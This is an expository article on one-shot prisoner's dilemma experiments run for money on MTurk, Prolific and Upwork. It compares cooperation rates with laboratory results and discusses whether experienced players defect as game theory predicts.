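# The prisoner's dilemma played for money on crowdsourcing platforms: how often people cooperate and what it shows about defection

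## The game, the prediction of defection and how it is run online

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version, two anonymous people play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Standard game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose) predicts that both will defect if they care only about their own earnings.

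Since about 2010, researchers have run the one-shot game with thousands of people on crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do short tasks for small payments. The main ones are Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a general marketplace, and Prolific, which was built for research. Typically 40 to 60 percent of players cooperate, but researchers disagree about why. Players may misunderstand the game, care about the stranger they are playing with, bring habits from ordinary life, or expect the other player to cooperate.

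The game's name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they face only a minor charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. The two colleagues did not defect in every round, and the mathematician John Nash commented at the time that this left open whether defecting would be rational in a single round.

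### The payoffs

Four amounts of money define the game. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Many researchers add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. Without it, a pair could earn at least as much in total if one player cooperated and the other defected, and it would be less clear what "cooperating" achieves. Some well-known experiments break this condition. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, set T at $7, P at $2 and S at $1, and varied R from $3 to $6. With R at $3, two cooperators earn $6 in total, while a cooperator and a defector earn $8. With R at $4, both totals are $8. All four of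 their games still satisfy T > R > P > S, so the prediction of defection applies to each.

In *The online laboratory*, Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011) used a very simple payoff matrix on MTurk. Option A is cooperation and option B is defection. Each cell gives the player's own payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick A** | $0.70, $0.70 | $0, $1.00 |
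| **You pick B** | $1.00, $0 | $0.30, $0.30 |

Suppose the partner picks A. Then B pays $1.00 and A pays $0.70, so defecting gains 30 cents. If the partner picks B, then B pays $0.30 and A pays nothing, so defecting again gains 30 cents. The partner, meanwhile, loses 70 cents when you defect, whichever option the partner has picked. To cooperate in this game is to give up 30 cents so that a stranger can have 70. (The second condition holds too, since $1.40 is more than $1.00.)

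The gain from defecting need not be the same in both cases. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the expected gain is

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

In the matrix above, the gain from defecting is $0.30 for every q. In one of the games run for *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), T, R, P and S were 800, 500, 200 and 20 points. Defecting therefore earned a player 300 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperated and 180 more if the other player defected, so the gain depends on q but never falls below 180.

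### Dominance and equilibrium

An action is dominant if it pays a player more than the alternative whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant in every prisoner's dilemma because it pays more both when the other player cooperates (T > R) and when the other player defects (P > S).

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. In the MTurk matrix, a cooperator would gain 30 cents by switching to B whether the other player cooperates or defects, so no outcome in which anyone cooperates is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because when both players defect, either would lose 30 cents by switching to A.

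The dominance argument is the less demanding of the two. In most games, a player has to work out whether the other player is rational and whether that player thinks they are rational too. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs. The one-shot game is therefore an unusually clean test, because a player who wants money earns more by defecting, whatever they believe about their partner. Misjudging the partner can't explain why such a player would cooperate.

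### Money and what players want

So far this is arithmetic, which no experiment could disprove. Predicting that real people will defect requires the further assumption that each player cares only about their own money. Here, "the Nash prediction" means mutual defection derived from that assumption.

Experimenters control how much money players can win but have much less control over what players want. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls a set of rules with money attached a "game protocol" and uses "game" only for a protocol together with the players' preferences over its outcomes. In Weibull's example, a bargaining experiment, one person can offer another 10 percent of a sum, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Many people refuse. A person who would rather have nothing than accept a tenth is doing what equilibrium theory prescribes for someone with that preference, though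 researchers at first took such refusals as evidence against the theory. The refusals contradicted a combination of assumptions about what people want, what they know and whether they act on it.

A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma either wants something besides their own money, has not understood the payoff table, or has understood it and failed to act accordingly. Experimental economists have traditionally relied on induced-value theory, the idea that an experimenter can decide what participants will value by attaching payments to outcomes. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, counts it among the field's founding principles, along with a ban on deceiving participants, and asks how well these principles hold up now that so much of the work is online. When players cooperate in a one-shot game, the payments may not have induced the values the experimenter intended.

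Some theorists go further and hold that nobody ever cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cares about each of the partner's cents half as much as their own would value mutual cooperation in the MTurk matrix at 1.05 (0.70 plus half of 0.70) and defecting on a cooperator at 1.00. Against a defector, they would value cooperating at 0.50 and defecting at 0.45. Cooperating is therefore their dominant action. The money payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but the game is a different one when measured in utilities (numbers that rank outcomes by everything the player cares about).

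The game theorist Ken Binmore argues that anyone who cooperates was not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. He relies on revealed preference, the doctrine that utilities only record choices. If Adam would choose an action knowing what Eve will do, that action gets the higher payoff. If he would defect knowing that she will cooperate, and also knowing that she will defect, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and consistency requires him to defect when he does not know what she will do. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, thinks this argument fails because players never face the choices Binmore describes. They pick an action without knowing their partner's and never get to choose among all four outcomes, so what they do in the game cannot define their payoffs in it. But Lehtinen accepts the conclusion for a simpler reason. Payoffs are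 meant to include everything that moves a player, so a player who cooperates must have been moved by something the payoffs left out.

The conclusion seems right, at least for players who understand the game. A worker who misreads the table and clicks A reveals nothing about what they want. But the conclusion settles very little, because if the payoffs in a "prisoner's dilemma" are utilities, any consistent player defects and no experiment bears on the claim. Experiments can test only whether people defect when the payoffs are amounts of money.

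### What the prediction implies

If players want only their own money and understand the game, three things follow.

1. The cooperation rate is zero.
2. The cooperation rate does not change when the payoffs change, so long as T > R > P > S still holds. One could raise R in the MTurk matrix from $0.70 to $0.99, leaving a defector only a cent to gain against a cooperator, and everyone should still defect.
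3. Whether a player cooperates does not depend on what they believe about the partner, because the expected gain from defecting is positive for every q.

These assumptions can fail separately, which helps distinguish the rival explanations. If a tenth of players click at random and the rest defect, about 5 percent will cooperate instead of the predicted zero, and that rate will not change when the experimenter alters the payoffs. A rate that changes with the payoffs suggests that people have read the table and are weighing something besides their own gain.

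If people cooperate more when R is raised, that does not prove they are cooperating deliberately. Raising R makes cooperation more productive, but it also shrinks T − R, so cooperating by mistake costs less and people may take less care to avoid it. Players' beliefs are also hard to interpret. If cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do, their expectations may have shaped their choices, or they may have chosen first and then assumed that others are like them. Charness and colleagues asked players for their guesses only after they had chosen, and without warning them beforehand, which kept the question from influencing the choice but did not show which explanation is right.

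### How an online game runs

The researcher posts the study as a job alongside transcription and image labelling tasks, with a description general enough to fit every version of the experiment. Workers who accept it go to a separate website, where software randomly assigns each of them to one version. They earn a fixed fee for finishing, which was $0.50 in the study by Horton and colleagues. Because the fee doesn't depend on what they choose, it doesn't affect which action is dominant.

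The instructions explain that another participant faces the same two options, and show what each combination pays. Researchers generally call the options A and B, since people could tell from words like "cooperate" and "defect" which option is the nice one. A careless worker may still pick whichever option comes first, so Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta, in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, listed cooperation first for some participants and defection first for others, while Gächter and colleagues randomised which letter meant cooperation.

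Participants then answer comprehension questions about the payoffs. Horton and colleagues asked five. Two asked which of the participant's own choices, A or B, earns the participant more and which earns the other person more. Two asked the same about the other person's choice. The last asked what bonus the participant gets for picking B when the other person picks A (the answer is $1.00). Anyone who answers the first question correctly has stated the dominance argument, that B earns them more. Researchers handle wrong answers differently. Some let everyone play and compare the groups afterwards, some exclude people who fail, and Gächter and colleagues made participants answer eight questions about each game correctly before they could enter a decision.

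The participant then chooses, often within minutes of accepting the job and usually before having a partner. Workers arrive over hours or days, so the simplest method is to collect all the choices first and pair people up later. Chen, Dreber and colleagues did this in *The 21st century Mechanical Turk* and paid the maximum to anyone left without a partner. Pairing people afterwards does not affect the logic of the game, which requires only that neither player knows the other's choice when making their own.

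Researchers can match participants live, but dropouts are a problem. In one of their experiments, Gächter and colleagues paired people in real time, played a voice alert to anyone inactive for 30 seconds, and removed them if they stayed inactive for another 30. Of the participants recruited on MTurk, 24 percent dropped out, compared with 2 percent of University of Nottingham students who took part online in the same way. Participants whose partner had dropped out received one of the four outcomes of a randomly drawn game.

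Finally, the researcher works out each pair's payoffs and sends them as a bonus on top of the fee. The method depends on participants believing that their partner is real and that the bonus will come. Someone who doubts either is not facing the payoffs in the table. Horton and colleagues asked 205 MTurk workers and 192 members of a Harvard laboratory's participant pool how far they trusted experimenters to pay as described, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 5.41 for the MTurk workers and 5.74 for the laboratory pool. Online workers are a little more suspicious, but the gap looks too small to make it a different game.

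### Who gets paid, and for how many games

Online experiments are cheap partly because the payoffs are small. When Horton and colleagues ran the same game at Harvard, they made every payoff ten times larger. Researchers can also save money by keeping the payoffs large and paying only some of the participants, chosen at random. According to *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* (2016), most large-scale economic experiments do this.

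Paying only a random subset of participants does not change which choice is dominant. If one participant in ten gets paid, the expected gain from defecting in the MTurk matrix falls from 30 cents to 3, but defection still pays more whatever the other player does. People may not treat a one-in-ten chance of a dollar like a certain ten cents, however, and Charness and colleagues paid every participant to avoid relying on that assumption. The chance of payment also matters when comparing platforms. Rigotti and colleagues used the same payoffs, running up to $28, for laboratory students and online workers, but gave the online workers a lower chance that their decisions would count. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups could therefore come from who the players were or how likely they were to be paid. The cost per participant was $22.08 in the laboratory, $3.01 on MTurk, $4.36 on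 Prolific and $3.23 on the CloudResearch approved list, a vetted subset of MTurk workers.

A separate practice is to have each person play several games and pay everyone for one game drawn at random. Researchers do this in within-person designs, which compare the same person's choices under different payoffs. In a between-person design, each participant plays only one game, and researchers compare group averages.

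Gächter and colleagues did both with the same eight games. R was always 500 points, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S varied so that the incentives changed one at a time. In the within-person experiment, 162 Nottingham students and 160 MTurk workers played all eight games and learned no results until the end, so they could not respond to a partner's earlier choices. They could still learn from practice at deciding. A person who sees eight tables in a row that differ only in their numbers may also conclude that the experimenter expects the numbers to affect their choices, and choose accordingly.

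A between-person design removes that worry and comes closer to the strict meaning of one-shot, but it needs far more people. Gächter and colleagues aimed for 200 participants in each of the eight games, more than they could recruit through their university laboratory, so they ran that experiment only on MTurk, where 1,609 people completed it.

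## Cooperation rates recorded on crowdsourcing platforms and in laboratories

When Horton and colleagues ran their game in both settings, 47 percent of the 155 MTurk workers cooperated, compared with 37 percent of the 30 players at Harvard. Both groups read the same neutral instructions, and players were paired within their own group. If the two populations cooperated at the same rate, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance in about 29 percent of such comparisons (p = 0.294). The researchers reported no significant difference and took the result as a sign that a cheap online game can reproduce laboratory behaviour.

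Thirty people are too few to support that conclusion. The percentages correspond to 73 cooperators on MTurk and 11 out of 30 at Harvard. The true rate in the Harvard pool could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 54 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). MTurk workers could be anywhere from 9 percentage points less cooperative than the Harvard pool to 29 points more. If they were ten points more cooperative, a study with samples this size would find a significant difference less than one time in five. To detect that difference four times out of five, a researcher would need about 380 people in each group.

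The Harvard players also had ten times as much money at stake, which could have hidden or exaggerated a difference between the two groups of people. The Harvard sample does rule out a cooperation rate near zero.

In a separate game that Horton and colleagues reported in a 2010 working paper, 55 percent of 113 MTurk workers cooperated, compared with 47 percent in the published game. The difference is small enough to be chance. Each player earned $1.20 if both cooperated and $0.80 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $1.60 and the cooperator $0.40. Defecting therefore gained a player 40 cents and cost the partner 80. Cooperation was slightly better value in the published game, where giving up 30 cents brought the partner 70, but a cooperator who met a defector there earned nothing.

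### Students, laboratory volunteers and MTurk workers

Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, compared far larger groups by giving a long series of tasks, including a prisoner's dilemma, to students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of British Columbia, MTurk workers, and a representative sample of Americans.

In Snowberg and Yariv's *Online Appendix for "Testing the Waters"*, 819 Caltech students chose the dominant action, defection, 68 percent of the time and 995 MTurk workers chose it 57 percent of the time, so they cooperated 32 and 43 percent of the time. The 11-point gap is almost the same as the one between Harvard and MTurk, but these samples are large enough to give a narrower range for it, about 7 to 15 points.

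Cooperation rates in the laboratory don't seem to depend much here on which students sign up for experiments or on whether an experimenter is watching. Of the 819 Caltech students, who answered the survey outside the laboratory, 350 had taken part in laboratory experiments, and those 350 cooperated 33 percent of the time. The keenest volunteers among them cooperated 31 percent of the time and the rest 34 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Snowberg and Yariv also brought 96 students into the laboratory and found no evidence that being observed changed what they did.

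So the gap in cooperation probably has more to do with who is playing, and Caltech students are an unusual comparison group. They solved more of the survey's pattern puzzles than the MTurk workers (1.8 out of 5 on average, against 1.3) and more of its trick questions (1.7 out of 3, against 1.4). In both the MTurk and representative samples, people who did better on these tasks were more likely to defect. Caltech selects for mathematical ability, so more of its students may see quickly that defecting pays more.

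Noise could also account for some of the gap. A person who clicks at random cooperates half the time, which pulls a low rate up towards 50 percent. If MTurk workers were a mixture of random clickers and people who behave like Caltech students, about 61 percent of the workers would have to be clicking at random to bring the rate up to 43 percent. That is close to the 60 percent of MTurk observations that Rigotti and colleagues attributed to noise in an early version of their study, compared with 19 percent on Prolific.

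The MTurk workers in Snowberg and Yariv's study seem to have chosen carefully rather than clicked at random. All participants also played dictator games, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. The researchers estimated that noise made up 18 percent of the variation in giving on MTurk and 15 percent at Caltech. Workers who gave more were also more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which random clicking would not produce. In August 2019 the researchers repeated the survey with 1,264 MTurk workers at half the pay. The cooperation rate was 44 percent, both in the full sample and after they removed the 212 people who had failed at least one attention check.

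MTurk workers gave a stranger 26 tokens out of 100 on average and Caltech students gave 14, which fits the idea that the workers were more generous. But when the researchers halved the amount the stranger received for each token given, the students cut their giving to 9 tokens while the workers still gave 25. The workers may have been more generous, but they seem to have thought less about how much the stranger would receive.

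### Pooled data from 31 MTurk studies

*Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) pooled every one-shot prisoner's dilemma that Capraro's research group had run since 2013. The 31 studies contain 10,951 choices by MTurk workers living in the US, all of whom had passed four comprehension questions, including one about which choice would earn them the most. Because many workers had taken part more than once, Capraro kept only each person's first choice, which left 7,322 choices.

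These games have a simpler form than a table of four payoffs. Each player starts with a small sum e, between 10 and 50 cents, and can keep it or transfer it to the other player, who receives it multiplied by m. The payoffs are therefore

T = e(1 + m), R = em, P = e, S = 0.

A player who keeps the money always earns e more, and the partner earns e × m less. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever m is greater than 1.

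The cooperation rate was 49.7 percent among women and 45.2 percent among men, so the overall rate was about 47 percent if men and women took part in similar numbers. The published study by Horton and colleagues also reports a rate of 47 percent on MTurk, but that figure includes workers who got comprehension questions wrong. Among the 74 workers who got all five questions right, the rate was 39 percent.

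Capraro's average combines very different games. The multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 10, so giving up 10 cents would bring the partner 11 cents in some studies and a dollar in others. Some studies also let players transfer part of the money, and a player who gave half counts as half a cooperator. The 47 percent is therefore the average share of the money that people gave away, and it could be a poor estimate of what an American MTurk worker does in any one game.

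The rate was much lower in one game of this type. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2017) gave American MTurk workers 10 cents each and doubled whatever they transferred. After excluding people who failed the comprehension questions or took part twice, they had 257 players. In the baseline group, which played without answering a question first, 32.9 percent cooperated. Among players who first answered a question about what they, or their society, considered the morally right thing to do, 48.0 percent cooperated (p = 0.023). The baseline group was only about a third of the sample, so its rate could be off by ten points in either direction. Even so, the question seems to have raised the rate by about as much as the difference between Caltech students and MTurk workers, without changing anyone's payoffs.

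Horton and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 169 MTurk workers, using the payoffs from their working paper. Some workers read a passage about charity from the Gospel of Mark, and others read a passage of equal length about fish. The religious passage raised cooperation only among people who reported an experience that convinced them God exists. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but splitting 169 people four ways leaves small groups, so the result deserves less confidence than its p-value of 0.008 alone would justify.

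### Freelancers on Upwork

Fulker and Riedl (2024), in *Cooperation in the Gig Economy*, recorded a far higher rate on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers for skilled work such as programming, accounting and graphic design. In May 2022 they paid 122 freelancers from 66 countries $6 each to complete a short survey that began with a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = $2.00, R = $1.50, P = $0.50 and S = $0. Eighty-five percent cooperated. Sampling error can't explain so high a rate, because the lower end of the confidence interval is about 78 percent.

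An earlier pilot gave almost the same result, with 86 percent of 113 freelancers cooperating. In the pilot, the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the game came at the end of the survey, whereas in the main study they were labelled A and B and the game came first. Fulker and Riedl conclude that neither moral labels nor the questions around the game had much effect.

Their explanation is ingroup bias, a tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Most respondents said they identified with the community of freelancers, but those who identified more strongly were no more likely to cooperate. Respondents' expectations of others did predict their choices, with cooperators expecting 68 percent of respondents to cooperate and defectors expecting 44 percent. Fulker and Riedl therefore suggest that freelancers cooperated because they expected fellow freelancers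 to do the same, not because they valued belonging to the group.

Ingroup bias does not explain why cooperation is higher on Upwork, because MTurk workers also play against other workers on their own platform. Fulker and Riedl see little reason why people should identify with Upwork more than with other platforms. If they are right, ingroup bias should raise cooperation on MTurk to a similar level.

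The payoffs may have encouraged cooperation. Defecting gained a freelancer 50 cents and cost the partner $1.50, three times as much. In the MTurk game at the start of this section, the partner lost a little over twice what the defector gained. Still, among the earlier experiments Fulker and Riedl cite, those with the payoffs most favorable to cooperation reached cooperation rates of only 60 to 70 percent.

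The survey also had no comprehension question, so nobody knows how many of the freelancers understood that defecting paid more. Random clicking could not have produced 85 percent, but the printed questionnaire lists the cooperative option first, as A, so a habit of picking the first option would inflate the rate. The pilot doesn't resolve this, because someone who ignored the payoffs would probably be drawn to a button marked "Cooperate".

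The freelancers may also have wanted to look like good colleagues to the researchers, who were their clients and paid generously, at about $60 an hour. The survey promised confidentiality, but an Upwork freelancer has a public profile and a reputation to protect. Horton and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that workers on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork, were not anonymous and that employers could easily contact them. Only about a quarter of the freelancers invited took part, and those who did differed from the rest in location and hourly rate. Fulker and Riedl reweighted their data to correct for these differences and found that their main results barely changed. Obliging people may also have been more likely to accept the invitation, though, and reweighting can't correct for that.

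### Gender, age and country

In Capraro's pooled data, women cooperated 4.5 percentage points more often than men, a small but well-supported gap. Women might have happened to join the studies with the most generous multipliers, so Capraro also measured the gap within each of the 31 studies. It averaged 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.7. Allowing for age and education reduced it to 2.9. Some earlier studies found that men cooperated more, some that women did, and some no difference. Most were probably too small to tell, since a study needs about 1,900 women and 1,900 men to have a good chance of detecting a 4.5-point gap.

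In Snowberg and Yariv's data, men at Caltech were more likely than women to defect, but the main MTurk sample and the representative sample of Americans showed no significant difference. A sample of about a thousand people would probably miss a gap as small as the one Capraro found, so these results hardly contradict that finding.

The gender result in the religious-passage experiment is harder to use. Horton and colleagues state that women were more likely to cooperate, but they describe coding men as 1 and women as 0, which would mean their positive coefficient shows that men were more likely to cooperate. One of the two must be a mistake. The coefficient is also suspiciously large, at a gap of about 20 points.

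They found no effect of age in that experiment, and Fulker and Riedl found none on Upwork. Neither study had enough participants to detect a modest effect, and MTurk is poorly suited to detecting an age effect among older people. Only 7 percent of the main MTurk sample in Snowberg and Yariv were 55 or over, compared with 31 percent of their representative sample.

There is even less evidence on whether cooperation differs between countries. Capraro's data come entirely from the US. Horton and colleagues found no significant difference between workers inside and outside the US. Fulker and Riedl found none between continents, but their sample has fewer than two people per country, and only about 18 people defected. With so few defectors, the study could have missed even a large difference between countries.

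### The rates side by side

The table gives payoffs in the order T, R, P, S. If a study does not report when its data were collected, the year shown is the year of publication.

| Study | Platform or group | Year | Players | Payoffs | Excluded | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | MTurk | 2010 | 113 | $1.60, $1.20, $0.80, $0.40 | None reported | 55% |
| Horton and colleagues | MTurk | 2011 | 155 | $1.00, $0.70, $0.30, $0 | None | 47% |
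| Horton and colleagues | Harvard laboratory | 2011 | 30 | $10, $7, $3, $0 | None reported | 37% |
| Snowberg and Yariv | Caltech students | 2015 | 819 | Tokens | None reported | 32% |
| Snowberg and Yariv | MTurk | 2015 | 995 | Tokens, 300 to the dollar | None reported | 43% |
| Snowberg and Yariv | MTurk | 2019 | 1,264 | Tokens, 600 to the dollar | None (same rate without the inattentive) | 44% |
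| Capraro and colleagues | MTurk, US only | 2017 | 257 in all groups | $0.30, $0.20, $0.10, $0 | Failed comprehension questions; repeat players | 33% (48% after a moral question) |
| Capraro | MTurk, US only | 2013 to 2018 | 7,322 | $0.10 to $0.50, kept or multiplied by 1.1 to 10 | Failed comprehension questions; repeat choices | About 47% (average share given) |
| Fulker and Riedl | Upwork, 66 countries | 2022 | 122 | $2.00, $1.50, $0.50, $0 | None reported | 85% |

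The lowest of these rates is 32 percent, at Caltech. If every attentive student there had defected, nearly two thirds of the students would have had to choose at random to produce that rate.

The online samples mostly cooperated more than the students did. But the baseline group in the moral-question experiment cooperated about as rarely as the Caltech students, and Fulker and Riedl cite a laboratory experiment in which 75 percent of undergraduates cooperated, a higher rate than in any of the MTurk samples. Harvard and Caltech may not be typical universities.

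Six of the seven MTurk rates fall between 40 and 60 percent. Averaging them would not give a reliable estimate of the true rate of cooperation, because the studies differ in their payoffs, in whom the researchers excluded and in what people read just before choosing, and any of these may shift the rate by several points. Nearly all the online figures also come from MTurk, and Prolific's workers, who give less noisy answers, might cooperate at a different rate in the same game.

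## The view that players who know the game defect

In most of these studies, each person made one choice and learned the result only later. Some game theorists therefore think the usual cooperation rate of 40 to 60 percent shows only how beginners play. They expect people to defect once they know the game, so a fair test of the Nash prediction would let the same people play it many times.

Ken Binmore has defended this position for decades. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that somewhat more than half of players cooperate the first time, and denies that any game theorist should have expected otherwise. He argues that game theory predicts behaviour fairly well when three conditions hold. The problem must be simple and clearly presented, the players must earn enough for their choices to matter to them, and they must have ample time to learn by trial and error. Most people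 then end up close to a Nash equilibrium, even on the crude assumption that they care only about money. (This is a claim about money payoffs, so it is separate from his argument that nobody could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma measured in utilities.)

Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, points out that nothing could refute a theory whose defender explains away every awkward result by saying the players did not understand the game. Binmore's conditions avoid this problem by specifying in advance when a result would count against the theory. A one-shot game on MTurk is simple, but it pays cents and leaves no time to learn, so a cooperation rate of 47 percent there would not count against the theory, whereas the same rate after thirty games for decent money would.

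Binmore thinks most people will make small sacrifices for a stranger, and a few will make large ones. But he rejects inferring people's preferences from their first few choices in a game. He argues that newcomers are not yet maximising anything, so a formula fitted to their choices will fail to predict what they do an hour later. He gives the example of a tax authority that stops auditing because most people pay honestly. Most people would keep paying for a while, but some would soon notice that cheats went unpunished, and the money would eventually run out.

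Binmore's main evidence comes from public goods games, in which each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by keeping the money, but everyone earns more if all contribute than if no one does. He says that surveys of these experiments by Ledyard and by Sally both found that 90 percent of players end up contributing nothing. He also says that play in the prisoner's dilemma gets close to equilibrium, where both players defect, after about ten trials.

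### Mistakes and what they cost

People who are still learning a game need not make mistakes blindly. Someone who half understands a payoff table may notice a large loss and miss a small one. The logit choice model turns this idea into a formula. If G is the expected gain from defecting, then

cooperation rate = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × G)).

The number λ (lambda) measures how closely choices follow money. When λ is zero, payoffs have no influence and half the players cooperate by chance. As λ grows, the cooperation rate falls towards zero, which is the Nash prediction. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that a player sees the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks better. A small error can reverse the order of two options a few cents apart, but rarely does so when they are several dollars apart.

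In the published MTurk game by Horton and colleagues, a player gained $0.30 by defecting, and 47 percent of players cooperated. Rearranging the formula gives λ = ln(0.53 / 0.47) / 0.30, or about 0.40 per dollar. At Harvard, where the payoffs were ten times larger, a player gained $3 by defecting. With the same λ, the predicted cooperation rate is 1 / (1 + exp(0.40 × 3)), or about 23 percent.

Eleven of the 30 Harvard players (37 percent) cooperated. If the true rate were 23 percent, a group of 30 would include 11 or more cooperators about 7 percent of the time, so the result is too imprecise to refute the model.

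A closer match would not have confirmed it either, because almost any Harvard cooperation rate up to 50 percent would have fitted. With 155 players, the true MTurk rate could plausibly be as low as 39 percent, which would make λ about 1.5 and the Harvard prediction about 1 percent. It could also be 50 percent, which would make λ zero and the Harvard prediction 50 percent.

Defecting always pays more, so the model's formula can never give a cooperation rate above 50 percent, and it cannot account for the 85 percent on Upwork. Something else must make people more likely to cooperate. Binmore argues that newcomers habitually follow a norm from daily life, where people meet again and can punish a cheat, and that they learn the game later.

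Beliefs about the partner can also affect how often people make mistakes. In Gächter and colleagues' game, defecting gained a player more against a cooperator than against a defector, so a player who expects cooperation loses more by mistakenly cooperating and should do it less often. If players make mistakes in this way and also correctly judge how often others cooperate, theorists call the result a quantal response equilibrium.

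In these terms, Binmore's claim about experience is that λ rises with practice.

### Thirty-two games against changing partners

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, gave students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, a lot of practice at the game. In three laboratory sessions of ten people each, every student played 32 one-shot games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. Defecting against a cooperator paid 14 or 18 points, and mutual defection paid 4 or 8. Each of the four combinations of these payoffs came up once in every four games. Each point was worth 5 cents. A game lasted a minute, and players could change their choice during it, but only their final choice counted and they could not see their partner's choice until the end.

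From the thirteenth game on, the average rate of mutual cooperation was zero. The payoffs made no visible difference.

Mutual cooperation is a stricter measure than the cooperation rate because it counts only pairs in which both players cooperate. If 10 percent of players cooperated, independently of each other, both players would cooperate in only 1 percent of pairs. So a few students may have kept cooperating, and in a small share of pairs one player did. But a cooperation rate of 40 percent would have produced mutual cooperation in about 16 percent of pairs, far more than occurred.

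Low pay does not explain the difference from MTurk. In the easiest of the four games, defecting gained a student 20 cents and cost the partner 50, so cooperating was slightly better value than in the MTurk game. Even if 10 percent of the experienced students still cooperated in the easiest game, λ would be about 11 per dollar, more than 25 times the MTurk figure. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in more than experience, but the difference is very large and in the direction Binmore expects.

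Other students from the same pool played with the same payoffs, but they could see the partner's choice at once, respond to it at any time during the minute, and earn money continuously. Their median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. When the researchers instead divided the minute into eight rounds, the median was 25 percent. The students learned to cooperate when a partner could respond quickly to a defection and to defect when the partner could not respond at all, so they had evidently not become habitual defectors.

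This is strong evidence that one-shot cooperation can fade quickly, but it comes from only 30 people and does not show why they stopped cooperating. Some may have worked out that defecting earns more, while others may have been willing to cooperate with a cooperator but given up after meeting several defectors.

### Why cooperation declines

The same question arises for public goods games, where researchers have also seen the decline online. In *Conducting Interactive Experiments Online*, Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017) put 248 MTurk workers and 72 laboratory participants at Harvard and Yale into groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round everyone received 20 points and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so players got back only 0.4 of each point they contributed.

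MTurk workers contributed 15.0 points on average in the first round and 7.9 in the tenth. The laboratory groups went from 11.0 to 4.6. Contributions fell at similar rates in both settings, and the online workers simply started higher. (Only 53 percent of the online groups kept all four members to the end of the experiment, and these averages leave out the rest.)

After ten rounds, neither group had reached the point Binmore describes, where 90 percent contribute nothing. The MTurk workers still gave an average of 7.9 points in the tenth round, and because nobody could give more than 20, at least 39 percent of them must have given something. Players in a fixed group also have a selfish reason to contribute early on, since it may encourage the others to contribute.

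Many economists attribute the decline to conditional cooperation. Most people are willing to contribute if others do, but cut back when they see some group members contributing less than they are. On this account, players learn about each other, and their preferences don't change. As Andreozzi notes, this also explains the restart effect. When experimenters form new groups after cooperation has collapsed, people begin contributing again, which would be odd if they had just learned that contributing is a mistake. A defender of Binmore can reply that contributing for a round or two in each new group costs only a few cents, which may be too little for anyone to learn from.

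Andreozzi thinks newer evidence favours the learning explanation. In a 2016 experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, many of the people who played with computers that contributed at random still matched the computers' contributions, though there was nobody to reciprocate. This suggests that some apparent conditional cooperators are confused about the game.

Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) asked players in every round how much they would give in response to each level of contribution by others. This tests the two accounts against each other, because someone who has only lost faith in the group should still be willing to match a generous one. Most players began as conditional cooperators, but by the tenth round about 60 percent counted as purely selfish. So experience changed what many people were willing to do, as well as what they expected. A large minority had not become selfish after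 ten rounds, though they might have with more time.

### Backward induction and a month of play on MTurk

The longest test of this kind used a prisoner's dilemma in which partners stayed together for ten rounds. In a repeated game, cooperating may pay for a while because a partner can answer a defection in the next round. Backward induction is an argument that cooperation should never start. In the tenth round, no later round remains in which a partner could respond, so both players defect. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will affect the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so two players who want only money, and who each know that the other reasons this way, will defect in all ten.

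The argument depends heavily on what each player believes about the other. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, T, R, P and S are 7, 5, 3 and 1 points, and your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game. Defecting from the start earns you 34 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns you 52. A selfish player who thinks such partners are common enough should therefore cooperate until close to the end.

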